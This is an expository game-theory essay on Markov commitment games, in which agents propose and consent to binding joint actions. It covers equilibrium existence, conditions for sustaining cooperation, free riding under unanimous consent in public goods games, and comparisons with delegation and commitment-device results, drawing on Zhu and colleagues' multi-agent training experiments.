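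The rewriting is useful because it lets us apply theorems about ordinary Markov games. As Deng and colleagues recount, Fink proved that every Markov game with finitely many agents, states and actions, and a discount factor below 1, has an equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. In the enlarged game, a stationary policy consists of exactly the three policies φᵢ, ψᵢ and πᵢ. The state (s, no agreement) does not include the agents' proposals, so an agent's behaviour there can depend only on s, as the definition of πᵢ requires. Every finite Markov commitment game therefore has an equilibrium in such policies.

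Deng and colleagues gave their own proof of existence, and its main idea is easy to follow. Take any set of policies and, in each state, shift some probability towards the actions that would bring an agent more than its current policy does:

new probability of a = (old probability of a + gain from a) / (1 + sum of all gains).

The gain from an action is the amount by which its value exceeds the agent's current value, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma example have proposed C. Consenting brings Row −1.1 on average, because Column consents nine times out of ten, while refusing brings −2. Row's current mixture of the two is worth −1.19, so the gain from consenting is 0.09, and the rule raises Row's probability of consenting from 0.9 to 0.99/1.09, or about 0.908 (own calculation for a single period). Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem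 guarantees that it leaves at least one set of policies unchanged. Those policies are an equilibrium, because no agent has an action worth more than its current value.

An agent also cannot improve its payoff in a stationary equilibrium by remembering more than the current state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that if all the other agents follow fixed stationary policies, the remaining agent faces an ordinary decision problem in which they are part of the environment. Such a problem always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. If Column keeps its policies from the Prisoner's Dilemma example, Row does best by always proposing C and always consenting to (C, C). This raises the probability of agreement to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and Row's expected payoff to −1.28 (own calculation).

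The existence theorem does not guarantee that agents will reach an agreement. If all agents always refuse and play an equilibrium of the original game, none can gain by consenting alone, because one agent's consent has no effect by itself (own calculation).

### The assumptions behind the rules

In a Markov commitment game, an agent's proposal covers only its own action. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with a contract mechanism by Edward Hughes and others, in which each agent proposes a plan for everybody and the plans bind only if they are identical. With ten agents and two actions each, an agent has two possible proposals for itself but 1,024 possible plans for everybody. But agents who can propose only their own actions may fail to coordinate. Two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge may each propose to wait, and neither can propose that the other go first.

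A proposal must also be a definite action, and Zhu and colleagues' conference poster lists the lack of random and conditional proposals as a limitation. In the game of fight-or-relinquish, a coin toss over who relinquishes is worth 5 to each player, compared with 2 from fighting, but the players cannot propose one. Choosing their proposals at random doesn't help, because they consent only after seeing the result. A player chosen to relinquish can refuse, fight, and get at least 2 instead of nothing (own calculation for a single period). The devices in the commitment folk theorem avoid this problem by binding both players before the draw.

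An agreement takes effect only if every agent consents. If two of three agents want to make an agreement with each other and the third refuses, those two cannot go ahead without it. Agents also cannot make counter-offers before they act, whereas Xiong's negotiators can reject a package and try again before they play.

The environment itself serves as the commitment device, so once every agent has consented, none can break the agreement, and enforcing it requires no resources. This is easy to arrange in a simulation because the program that runs the environment can carry out the agreed actions. Outside a simulation, someone has to supply the device. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) mentions decentralized cryptographic mechanisms as one possibility, but notes that they introduce security and integrity risks.

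No-agreement play doesn't depend on what the agents proposed or who refused. An agent therefore can't treat a partner who made a fair offer differently from one who made a greedy offer. Because a refusal leaves every agent unbound, an agent also can't bind itself to punish a refusal, whereas players in the construction by Kalai and colleagues can do so with fallback actions.

Finally, every agent observes the full state and the complete joint proposal. This excludes cases where, for example, one country doesn't know how strong its rival's army is.

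### Agreement without disclosure

In return for these restrictions, agents never have to disclose how they make decisions. Zhu and colleagues write that agents must reveal their commitment strategies in the conditional commitment games of Kalai and colleagues and of Forges, and their source code in the approach of DiGiovanni and Clifton. They consider such disclosure impractical in many cases. They add that conditional commitments can refer to one another without end and may be incompatible.

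In a Markov commitment game, an agent reveals one action for the current state and then answers yes or no to the joint proposal. It does not have to reveal what it would do in other states, which other joint proposals it would have accepted, or how it will act if the others refuse. Two agents with entirely different software can reach an agreement as long as they share a list of actions.

The advantage is clearest in comparison with programs that read each other's code. Kalai and colleagues' devices already avoid endless chains of conditions, but their players must give their conditions to the devices, whereas agents in a Markov commitment game can see the joint proposal and judge it themselves. The rules of the game also don't specify how agents learn their policies, and in one version of Zhu and colleagues' training method, the agents have full access to each other's policies while they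 learn.

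## Which outcomes become equilibria when agents may commit

Zhu and colleagues proved one theorem about which agreements are stable, Proposition 4.1, which states that mutual cooperation is a "Pareto-dominant Nash equilibrium" of the Prisoner's Dilemma once the players can make proposals and bind themselves to them. The idea behind the proof also works in other games, where it shows what voluntary commitment can and can't achieve.

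### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues construct, each player follows these policies:

- Propose C.
- Consent if the other player has proposed C, and refuse to cooperate with a player who has proposed D. (If both have proposed D, either answer will do.)
- Defect if there is no agreement.

Both players therefore propose C and consent, and each gets −1. Suppose Column keeps to these policies while Row tries something else:

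| What Row does | What happens | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the policies | Both consent to (C, C) | −1 |
| Proposes D, and defects without an agreement | Column refuses, and both defect | −2 |
| Proposes D, but cooperates without an agreement | Column refuses, and Row cooperates alone | −3 |
| Proposes C, refuses (C, C) and defects | Both defect | −2 |
| Proposes C, refuses (C, C) and cooperates | Row cooperates alone | −3 |
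| Proposes C and accepts (C, C), but changes anything else | Both consent to (C, C) | −1 |

Row can't gain by randomizing among these options, because its payoff would be an average of numbers no higher than −1. It could do better only by defecting while Column had to cooperate, which would give it 0. Row would consent to that, but Column sees the proposal first and refuses.

If the game repeats, Column's policies stay the same, so Row faces this table again in every period and can never get more than −1. This equilibrium exists even if the players care only about the present, whereas with these payoffs the threat to defect forever sustains cooperation only if the discount factor is at least ½ (own calculation).

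The proof covers Nash equilibrium, but the same policies are also subgame-perfect. After a refusal both players defect, which is an equilibrium of the original game. A player asked to cooperate with a defector gets −2 by refusing and −3 by consenting. Neither player gains by refusing (C, C) (own calculation).

Zhu and colleagues point out that mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the game with commitment. It can arise when both players refuse every proposal, but also when both would accept (C, C). If both propose D and Row alone switches to proposing C, the joint proposal has Row cooperating and Column defecting. Row does better to refuse it, so Row still gets −2 (own calculation).

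Zhu and colleagues use "Pareto-dominant" to mean Pareto-efficient. Game theorists more often call an equilibrium Pareto-dominant if it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium does. Neither property implies the other. Without commitment, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is Pareto-dominant in the usual sense, but it is inefficient. In other games, two players may prefer different efficient equilibria, and then neither equilibrium is dominant.

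Mutual cooperation in the game with commitment has both properties. No player will agree to cooperate alone for −3, because a player who refuses and defects gets at least −2. If the players don't agree, both defect, because defecting is better whatever the other does. Every equilibrium therefore leads only to mutual cooperation, mutual defection or a mixture of the two, and no player gets more than −1 (own calculation).

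### A test for one-shot games

The same reasoning gives a test for any one-shot game with two or more agents. Write uᵢ(a) for agent i's payoff when the agents take the joint action a, and let π be their no-agreement play, which may involve chance. If agent i refuses a proposal, the others play their parts of π, and the most that i can get is its payoff from a best reply to them. Call this amount bᵢ(π), agent i's refusal payoff. The result is then:

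*A joint action m can be the certain outcome of a Nash equilibrium exactly when some no-agreement play π satisfies uᵢ(m) ≥ bᵢ(π) for every agent i.* This result and the proofs below are my own calculations.

To prove that the condition is sufficient, suppose such a π exists. Let every agent propose its part of m, consent only to m, and play its part of π if there is no agreement. The agents then carry out m. If an agent proposes something else, the others refuse, and if an agent refuses m, there is no agreement. In both cases the others play their parts of π, so the deviating agent gets at most bᵢ(π), which is no more than it gets from m.

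To prove that the condition is necessary, take any equilibrium that always leads to m, and let π be its no-agreement play. Each agent i can refuse all proposals and play its best reply to the others' parts of π, which gives it bᵢ(π). In equilibrium no agent gains by doing this, so uᵢ(m) is at least bᵢ(π) for every i. This step relies on the rule that no-agreement play doesn't depend on what the agents proposed or who refused, so an agent considering refusal knows how the others will play.

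The test is simpler with two agents, because Row's refusal payoff depends only on what Column does without an agreement, and vice versa. If there is no agreement, each can hold the other to its minmax value, which is the lowest possible refusal payoff. So two agents can reach exactly the joint actions that give each of them at least its minmax value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the minmax value is −2, this allows mutual cooperation and mutual defection and excludes the two outcomes where only one agent defects.

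The argument doesn't require a finite list of actions. For example, the two shops that couldn't reach the more profitable price of 1/2 by giving up options can reach it in a Markov commitment game. Each shop can propose 1/2, accept only if the other has also proposed 1/2, and otherwise charge 1/3. If a shop proposes a slightly lower price, the other refuses, and the first earns at most 0.222 instead of 0.25 (own calculation).

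### One fallback for everybody

With three or more agents, the same no-agreement play has to deter all of them at once, and it may not be able to. A game from Renault and Tomala (2004), in *Communication equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with imperfect monitoring*, shows the difficulty. Here it is with more descriptive names for the actions. Agents 1 and 2 can each hold back or grab. A third agent, whose own payoff is always 0, can wait, hit agent 1 or hit agent 2. The table gives the payoffs of agents 1 and 2:

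| | Third waits | Third hits agent 1 | Third hits agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Only agent 1 grabs** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Only agent 2 grabs** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Both grab** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Agents 1 and 2 each have a minmax value of 0, because agent 3 can always hit either one. Minmax values alone would allow an agreement in which agents 1 and 2 hold back and agent 3 waits, for payoffs of 0 each, but at least one of agents 1 and 2 will refuse it. Suppose that without an agreement agent 3 hits agent 1 with probability x and agent 2 with probability y. An agent that refuses and grabs gets at least 1 whenever agent 3 doesn't hit it, so refusing gives agent 1 at least 1 − x and agent 2 at least 1 − y. Since x + y can't exceed 1, these two payoffs add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be higher than the 0 that the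 agreement offers (own calculation).

This outcome is inefficient, but efficient outcomes can also be unattainable. If the third agent earned 5 when it waited and the others held back, and 0 otherwise, this outcome would be efficient and the agents still could not reach it (own calculation).

Renault and Tomala studied repeated games in which players may learn that someone has cheated without learning who. When that happens, players have to punish all the suspects together, so Renault and Tomala replace individual rationality with a stricter requirement, joint rationality. They showed that the payoffs (0, 0, 0) are impossible in equilibrium in their version of this game, even with a mediator to help players coordinate. Laclau and Tomala (2017), in *Repeated games with public deterministic monitoring*, express joint rationality through weighted averages of the players' payoffs. In the example,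 the others can hold either agent 1 or agent 2 to 0, but they can't push the average of the two refusal payoffs below ½ (own calculation). Agents in a Markov commitment game face the same problem even if they know who refused, because the rules don't let them act on that knowledge.

A group may also find it harder to punish even a single agent, because agents choose their no-agreement actions independently. Suppose a smuggler can use either of two gates, and two guards catch him only if both are at the gate he picks. If one coin toss decides where both guards go, they catch him half the time. If each guard tosses a separate coin, they catch him a quarter of the time, and they can't guarantee more by choosing independently in any other way (own calculation). Kalai and colleagues let the punishers coordinate, as with the shared coin, when they extended their commitment folk theorem to more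 than two players.

### Threats that agents would carry out

The test so far allows agents to agree because of threats that nobody would carry out. Schelling's man at the door, for example, threatens to stab himself unless the householder pays him $10. Suppose a stabbing would cost each of them the equivalent of $100. The man proposes to leave quietly, the householder proposes to pay, and both consent. If the man's policy is to stab himself when there is no agreement, the householder does better to pay $10 than to lose $100, and their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The householder consents voluntarily but is still worse off than if the man had never come (own calculation).

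Subgame perfection removes this equilibrium. Whoever refuses, and whatever the proposal was, the agents end up playing the original game without constraints. Their no-agreement play must therefore be a Nash equilibrium of that game. An agent's best reply in an equilibrium brings it exactly its equilibrium payoff, so the test becomes:

*A joint action m can be the certain outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when the original game has a Nash equilibrium e, possibly mixed, such that uᵢ(m) ≥ uᵢ(e) for every agent i* (own calculation).

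The condition is sufficient because the agents can use the same policies as before. They propose and accept m, refuse all other proposals, and play e if there is no agreement. No agent wants to refuse m, and an agent who alone accepts another proposal changes nothing, because the others still refuse it. In Schelling's example, the man leaves quietly if the householder refuses to pay, so the householder refuses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, nothing changes, because mutual defection is both the equilibrium and the worst punishment.

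*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for cooperation among AI agents based on language models, includes a closely related theorem. If every player strictly prefers some joint action to a Nash equilibrium, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can achieve that joint action's payoffs when binding contracts are available, and also when mediators can act on players' behalf. One of the proofs uses the same policy of proposing a particular arrangement and approving nothing else.

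In a one-shot game, this condition also ensures that any agreement gives each agent at least as much as it would get in some equilibrium without commitment. If the original game has only one equilibrium, the ability to commit therefore can't make anyone worse off, whereas the devices of Kalai and colleagues can leave a player with less than it would get without commitment (own calculation).

### Delegates, devices and lotteries

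An older theorem about delegation has nearly the same form. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) found that when players hire agents to play for them under contracts that everyone can see, every Pareto-optimal outcome can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium. Kalai, writing with other colleagues, describes the theorem more narrowly, as covering outcomes without randomization that are a Pareto improvement on some equilibrium without randomization. In *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, Polo and Tedeschi later showed that when there are two principals with one agent each, every individually rational outcome can be an equilibrium, whether or not it is efficient.

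The table compares these results for two players who meet once. A "sure" outcome is a single joint action that the players take with certainty.

| Form of commitment | Outcomes it can sustain |
|---|---|
| Proposals and consent, Nash equilibrium | Every sure outcome at or above both minmax values |
| Proposals and consent, subgame-perfect equilibrium | Every sure outcome at least as good for both as some equilibrium of the original game |
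| Delegation, as Kalai and colleagues describe the 1991 theorem | Every sure outcome that improves on some equilibrium without randomization |
| Delegation in Polo and Tedeschi | Every sure outcome that is individually rational |
| Devices in the commitment folk theorem | Every lottery that is individually rational |

Polo and Tedeschi's set of equilibrium outcomes is larger than the subgame-perfect set for proposals and consent because a delegate's contract can make a threat credible. The principal pays the delegate to take an action that would hurt the principal, and the delegate takes it for the money. In a Markov commitment game, an agent whose proposal is refused chooses its own action and has no reason to hurt itself.

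Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 2 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. Without commitments, each produces 1/3 and earns about 0.111. Their combined profit is highest when each produces 1/4 and earns 0.125. If owners can pay their managers only according to the firm's own revenue and costs, each firm produces 2/5, according to a formula that Polo and Tedeschi cite from earlier work, and each firm's profit falls to 0.08. If the pay can also depend on the rival's profit, the owners can reach any individually rational outcome. Firms that use proposals and consent can agree on 1/4 each, but in a subgame-perfect equilibrium neither will accept less than 0.111. If only Nash equilibrium were required, a firm could make its rival accept zero profit by threatening to produce so much that the price fell to the cost of production (own calculation).

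According to Polo and Tedeschi, Michael Katz argued that delegation loses most of its strategic effect if a principal can secretly change a delegate's contract, because the rival can't respond to a change it doesn't see. Polo and Tedeschi found that threats made through delegates survive if secret side payments waste some money, and waste more as they get larger. Proposals and consent avoid this problem because an agreement binds the agents only after all of them have seen and accepted it.

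The commitment folk theorem reaches further in two ways. One is its use of lotteries, and Kalai and colleagues give an example in which the players can reach an agreement only by using one. A trend setter and a copier each choose style A, style B or withdrawal. If only one withdraws, the other gets 10, and if both do, neither gets anything. If both stay, the copier gets 3 and the trend setter 1 when their styles match, and the trend setter gets 3 and the copier 1 when they differ. Each can secure an average of 2 by tossing a coin between the styles. But no single outcome gives both of them 2 or more, so at least one of them will refuse any proposal of a single outcome, and they end up with an average of 2 each. If both bound themselves in advance to a fair lottery over who withdraws, they would get an average of 5 each (own calculation). Kalai and colleagues note that the delegation theorem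 does not help here either, because the game has no equilibrium without randomization.

The other advantage is in how agents punish. Because a device binds its owner to a fallback action, the fallback doesn't have to be an equilibrium. With more than two agents, devices can also respond to whoever has departed from the plan. With two agents and Nash equilibrium, however, this doesn't change which sure outcomes they can reach. They can reach every outcome that the commitment folk theorem allows except the lotteries.

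### From one period to many

In a Markov game, an agreement affects both the current payoffs and the next state, so the test has to use action values instead of payoffs. Suppose the agents plan to agree on the joint action m(s) in each state s. We first compute each agent's value Vᵢ(s) if everyone follows the plan, then use these values to compute the action values Qᵢ(s, a).

The plan can be a Nash equilibrium from every state if and only if each state has some no-agreement play for which no agent could get a higher Qᵢ by refusing m(s) and playing its best reply. For subgame perfection, the no-agreement play in each state must also be an equilibrium of the one-shot game with payoffs Qᵢ(s, a) (own calculation).

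It is enough to check one refusal at a time, because an agent faces an ordinary decision problem while the others keep to their policies. In such a problem, if changing a single step doesn't help in any state, changing several steps doesn't help either.

The difference between payoffs and action values can decide whether agents consent. Imagine two fishing fleets on a depleted sea. If both stay in port for a year, they catch nothing and the stock recovers. If both fish, they catch 1 each, and if only one does, it catches 4, but in either case the sea stays depleted. A recovered sea yields 3 a year to each fleet for good, whatever they do. With γ = 0.9, the recovered sea is worth 30 to each fleet, so an agreement to stay in port is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27. The action values in the depleted state are:

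| | Other fleet stays in port | Other fleet fishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay in port** | 27 | 24.3 |
| **Fish** | 28.3 | 25.3 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Without an agreement, both fleets fish, which is worth 25.3. The agreement is worth 27, so both accept it. If they looked only at this year's catch, they would refuse it, because it gives them 0 this year instead of 1 (own calculation).

The penalty for refusing this agreement is mild. If the fleets never agreed, they would catch 1 each every year, which is worth only 10. Refusing once is worth 25.3 because the fleets expect to agree next year. Expecting to agree later reduces the loss from refusing today, and in some games this can undermine cooperation that would otherwise hold.

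### Choosing among equilibria

Commitment adds equilibria without removing any of the original game's. Any equilibrium of the original game remains one if agents refuse every proposal, and the same is true of any Markov perfect equilibrium over many periods (own calculation). The fleets can keep fishing a depleted sea forever, even though they could agree to stop at any time. Delegation is different, since Fershtman and colleagues found that the efficient outcome can be the only equilibrium left.

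Still, there are reasons to expect cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with commitment. Suppose both players consent sincerely, meaning that they accept a proposal exactly when it is better for them than mutual defection. They then get −1 each if both propose C, and −2 each otherwise. Proposing C never hurts a player and may help (own calculation). If the players made their proposals in turn, as in Xiong's model of negotiations, Column would see that Row had proposed C and propose C too.

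Programs that learn by trial and error may not reach the better equilibrium. If two of them have settled on proposing D, neither gains when it alone tries proposing C (own calculation). Zhu and colleagues warn that agents may miss the better outcome because they explore inefficiently, even if their self-interest favours it. They therefore add a term to the training that rewards proposals that benefit all agents.

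Agents with opposed preferences may all want an agreement but disagree about which one. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, two people each choose whether to insist on having an indivisible item or yield it. If exactly one insists, that person gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both insist or both yield, neither gets anything. Either person getting the item can be an equilibrium of the game with commitment, and the rules favour neither outcome.

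If the two use the same strategy, they have to choose their proposals at random. Suppose they accept any division and, when their proposals clash, play the symmetric equilibrium of the original game, in which each insists with probability 3/5 and expects 1.2. In the symmetric equilibrium of the whole game, each has a 9/13 chance of proposing to insist and expects about 1.75 (own calculation). Kalai and colleagues describe a contract that does better. Each person puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope, and the first person gets the item if the numbers match, the second if they don't. Either person can guarantee an expected payoff of 2.5 by choosing a number at random, whatever the other does.

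## Many agents, unanimous consent and free riding

The cooperative equilibria described so far depend on each agent accepting one particular joint proposal and refusing all others, even those that would leave it better off than no agreement. If agents accepted every proposal better than no agreement, each could offer to do a little less than its share and still expect the others to accept.

### Accepting any improvement

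Agents that consent sincerely, as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example, say yes to a joint proposal m in state s if it is better for them than no-agreement play, that is, if Qᵢ(s, m) > Uᵢ(s) for agent i, and no otherwise. This is sensible because an agent's answer affects the outcome only if all the others say yes, and refusing a better deal then loses the difference. Refusing an improvement can still be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but only if at least two agents refuse it, so that none of them loses anything by refusing (own calculation).

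In the Prisoner's Dilemma, sincere consent is harmless because no player accepts a proposal to cooperate alone. But it hurts the two shops from earlier. They could agree to charge 1/2 each and earn 0.25, compared with 0.222 without an agreement. If one shop instead proposes to charge 0.45 while the other charges 1/2, it would earn 0.27 and its rival 0.225. The rival consents because 0.225 is still slightly more than 0.222. Either shop can undercut any mutually beneficial agreement in this way, so if the shops don't randomize, the only stable result is that both charge 1/3 and lose the whole gain from agreeing (own calculation).

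### The public goods game

With more agents, the same thing can happen even when each has only two actions. In a public goods game, each of N agents has one unit and either contributes it or keeps it. Suppose each contributed unit becomes 1.5 units, which all N agents share equally. If k agents contribute, then compared with nobody contributing,

- a contributor gains 1.5k/N − 1,
- a free rider gains 1.5k/N, and
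- the group as a whole gains 0.5k.

A contributor gets back at most 0.75 of its own unit, so without an agreement nobody contributes.

If ten agents all propose to contribute, each gains 0.5. If one of them instead proposes to keep its unit, it gains 1.35 and the others gain 0.35, so everyone still consents. A second free rider lowers each contributor's gain to 0.2, and a third lowers it to 0.05. With a fourth, the six remaining contributors would each lose 0.1, so they would refuse. Contributions therefore fall to seven and stay there. A contributor who withdrew would end the agreement and lose its gain of 0.05, while a free rider who contributed would see its gain fall from 1.05 to 0.2. There are also equilibria without any agreement, because if five or fewer agents propose to contribute, no other agent can make the agreement acceptable by joining alone (own calculation).

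In general, contributions should fall to the smallest whole number above N/1.5. Zhu and colleagues trained agents on this game in groups of four sizes, which makes a comparison possible. They don't make it themselves, and the predictions here are own calculations:

| Agents | Predicted contributors | Predicted total gain | Highest possible | Reported total gain | Reported agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
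| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.491 | 0.994 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.989 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 7 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.659 (±0.143) | 0.991 |

Zhu and colleagues print a reward formula that doesn't divide by N. Under that formula, an agent would get back 1.5 units for each unit it contributed, so there would be no dilemma, and ten agents could gain 140 in total. But they describe free riding as the dominant strategy, and their results are on the scale that division by N would give, so the division seems to be missing only from the printed formula (own calculation).

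The results for groups of two and three don't distinguish sincere consent from full cooperation, because both predict the same gain. (With three agents, two contributors would break even, so the prediction also assumes that agents refuse when they are indifferent.) The group of five is more informative, because its gain is within about 0.01 of the sincere-consent prediction and far below the maximum. The group of ten did slightly better than predicted, with an average of about 7.4 contributors per agreement. Zhu and colleagues averaged five training runs, so three runs with seven contributors and two with eight would produce that average.

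The agents also seem to have settled into fixed roles. If each of five agents proposed to contribute with probability 0.8, four would do so on average, but at least four would do so only 74% of the time. Agreements would be much rarer than they were (own calculation).

The training method could also explain the fit. Zhu and colleagues ran these experiments with the version that penalizes joint proposals if they leave any agent worse off than no agreement. The penalty disappears at almost exactly the number of contributors at which sincere agents start to consent. The penalty, rather than the prospect of others refusing, may therefore have stopped agents from cutting their contributions. The results suggest, but don't prove, that sincere consent allowed free riding to return. Training the same groups without the penalty would help separate the two explanations.

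The ten agents agreed 99% of the time but achieved only 73% of the possible gain. The outcome with seven contributors is still Pareto efficient, because the three free riders would lose from any change that helped the others. If the agents took turns free riding, each would gain 0.35 on average, compared with 0.5 if all contributed every time (own calculation).

Free riding gets worse as contributions become more productive. If each unit became 3 units instead of 1.5, an agreement among just four of the ten agents would benefit all four. Contributions would fall to four, and the group would achieve only 40% of the possible gain (own calculation).

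A high rate of agreement can also be misleading when agreements aren't binding. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) models a population whose members can accept a commitment and then still cooperate, defect or leave the game. The option to leave made them more willing to commit, but most then left, and cooperation fell to almost nothing once committing had even a small cost.

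### Holding out for everybody

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2006) studies a very similar game with human players. Each player first says whether they are willing to join an organization whose members must contribute everything they have. The willing players then vote, and the organization forms only if all of them approve. In a Markov commitment game the outsiders vote too, but this makes little difference here, since a free rider gains from the agreement and would approve it anyway.

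Kosfeld and colleagues proved that organizations of many sizes can form in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But if each player must have a single best choice at every stage, only the smallest organization that benefits its members can form. Larger organizations require members who would reject a smaller one even though it would benefit them, and the condition rules out refusals that lose a player nothing only because someone else is also refusing.

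In the experiment, people did that. Groups of four played 20 rounds, and each contributed point returned 0.4 points to every player in the first version and 0.65 in the second. The smallest beneficial organization had three members in the first version and two in the second. Yet 83% of the organizations that formed in the first version, and 68% in the second, included all four players. When only three players were willing to join, they went ahead 23% and 37% of the time, compared with 69% and 91% when all four were willing. Kosfeld and colleagues trace four groups in which one player dropped out of a working organization. The other three refused to continue without the dropout and cut their contributions. In three of these groups the dropout came back in the next round, and in the fourth the game had ended.

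So people seem more willing than the trained agents to refuse a profitable but lopsided deal. Refusing can restore full cooperation, but if the holdout doesn't give in, everyone loses an agreement that would have left them better off.

That happens more often in larger groups. *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) repeated the experiment with groups of 4, 8 and 12, with payoffs set so that an organization needed at least half the group to benefit its members. Organizations formed in 39%, 15% and 11% of rounds, respectively. In groups of every size, about a fifth of the participants always voted against organizations that included most people but not all, although they almost always approved those that included everyone. One such voter is enough for a veto. If a fifth of people vote this way, a random group of four has a 59% chance of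 containing at least one, and a group of twelve has a 93% chance (own calculation). Detemple and Kosfeld blame the unanimity rule for the failures, since group size didn't change how people felt about partial agreements.

In the larger groups, blocking an organization was also less effective at getting outsiders to join. After a vote blocked an organization that included most of the group, an outsider joined in the next round 28% of the time, compared with 45% in groups of four.

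Unanimous consent is hard to reach even when no agent objects on principle. If ten agents answer independently, each has to say yes about 99.9% of the time for all ten to agree 99.1% of the time, as Zhu and colleagues' agents did. A faulty agent that always refuses would reduce the gain of all ten to zero. One that always proposes to free ride would do far less damage, because the other nine could still contribute and produce a total gain of 4.5 (own calculation).

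### Plans for everybody and agreements among some

One remedy is the earlier rule that binds agents only if they all propose the same plan for the whole group. An agent then can't reduce its own contribution without preventing the agreement. If nine of the ten agents propose that everyone contributes and the tenth proposes an exception for itself, the tenth gets nothing instead of 0.5, so full cooperation no longer requires any agent to turn down a higher payoff.

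The difficult part is choosing the plan. With ten agents, 176 different plans have at least seven contributors, and each is an equilibrium if everybody proposes it. Every agent would most like a plan in which it free rides. If each agent picked one of the 176 at random, the chance that all ten would match is less than 1 in 10^20 (own calculation). The agents would need to talk first or follow a convention such as equal treatment.

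Zhu and colleagues attribute a mechanism of this kind to Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, but the contracts in that paper are between pairs of agents. Each agent either offers no contract or names a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two agents offer the same contract, the environment makes them carry out the actions. This matches Zhu and colleagues' description only when there are two agents in total.

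Hughes and colleagues tested the contracts in a game with three players, who each start with five chips. On every turn a player gives one of its chips to another player or throws it away, and those who finish with the most chips share a prize of 1. Two players who exchange chips can win 1/2 each and leave the third with nothing, but each has an incentive to accept chips without giving any. Programs that learned without contracts ended up throwing away all their chips, so each won 1/3. When two of the three could sign contracts, those two learned to exchange chips and shut out the third. When all three could sign, they competed for partners.

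An agreement among some agents can thus harm the rest. A unanimous consent rule, which obstructs cooperation in the public goods game, would have blocked these alliances, because the prize is fixed and the third player would have lost whatever the other two gained. Agreements between two agents are also too small to solve many problems. If two agents agree to contribute in a public goods game with a factor of 1.5, each gains 3/N − 1, which is positive only if there are no other agents (own calculation).

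Larger groups can use a threshold instead. Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, let a commitment take effect once a set number of players have joined it. If ten agents set the threshold at ten, nobody can free ride, but one holdout blocks the agreement. If they set it at eight, the agreement survives two holdouts, so two agents will want to hold out (own calculation).

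*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) proposes a mechanism that needs no vote. Each agent submits a function that specifies the most it will do, given what the others do. The mechanism finds the largest joint action that all the functions allow, then binds every agent to do at least its part. If ten agents each promise to contribute provided that all the others do, all ten contribute. An agent can opt out by promising nothing, and the others can still go ahead if their conditions allow it.

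An outcome is in the core of a game if no group of agents could make all its members better off by acting on its own. Under certain conditions on preferences, the outcomes that no group could improve on by changing its members' functions together are exactly those in the core of the original game. With ten agents who contribute all or nothing, the core includes both full contribution and the outcome with seven contributors and three free riders (own calculation). The mechanism therefore removes the veto without ruling out free riding. It also requires agents to disclose their conditions, which Markov commitment games were meant to avoid.

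### How the number of proposals grows

Each additional agent also makes joint proposals harder to evaluate. If every agent has A possible actions, N agents have Aᴺ possible joint proposals. With two actions each, there are 4 joint proposals for two agents, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. With four actions each, there are more than a million for ten agents. An agent's consent policy must cover every joint proposal that might come up in every state.

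Letting smaller groups make agreements doesn't avoid this growth, because the number of possible alliances also rises exponentially, as Hughes and colleagues note. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, but only 45 pairs. Restricting contracts to pairs keeps the numbers small. An agent with nine potential partners and two actions has only 37 possible offers, including no contract (own calculation).

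In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training took 4 hours with two agents, 7 with three, 12 with five and 32 with ten. From two agents to ten, the time grew eightfold, while the number of joint proposals grew 256-fold. Neural networks can generalize across proposals, and the public goods game makes this easy. All that matters to each agent is whether it would contribute and how many others would, which leaves 20 distinct cases for ten agents instead of 1,024 (own calculation). In a game where it matters who does what, it may not be possible to reduce the number of cases this way.

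## How far into the future a commitment reaches

In the basic Markov commitment game, an agreement lasts for one period. That is enough when some joint action benefits all the agents at once. It isn't enough when one agent has to give something up now and get it back later, as in this game from Zhu and colleagues:

| | Column plays A1 | Column plays A2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A1** | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
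| **Row plays A2** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does better with A2 whatever the other does, so without an agreement both play A2 and get 0. If one agent plays A1 while the other plays A2, the first loses 1 and the second gains 2. No joint action gives both agents more than 0, so one of them will refuse any one-step agreement to do this. But if they take turns playing A1, each gains 1 every two periods.

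### Taking turns

Zhu and colleagues had agents play this game for 16 periods. An agent that takes turns throughout receives eight favours and does eight, for a total payoff of 8 × 2 − 8 × 1 = 8. With their discount factor of 0.99, that payoff is worth about 7.3 to the agent that does the first favour and 7.5 to the other (own calculation).

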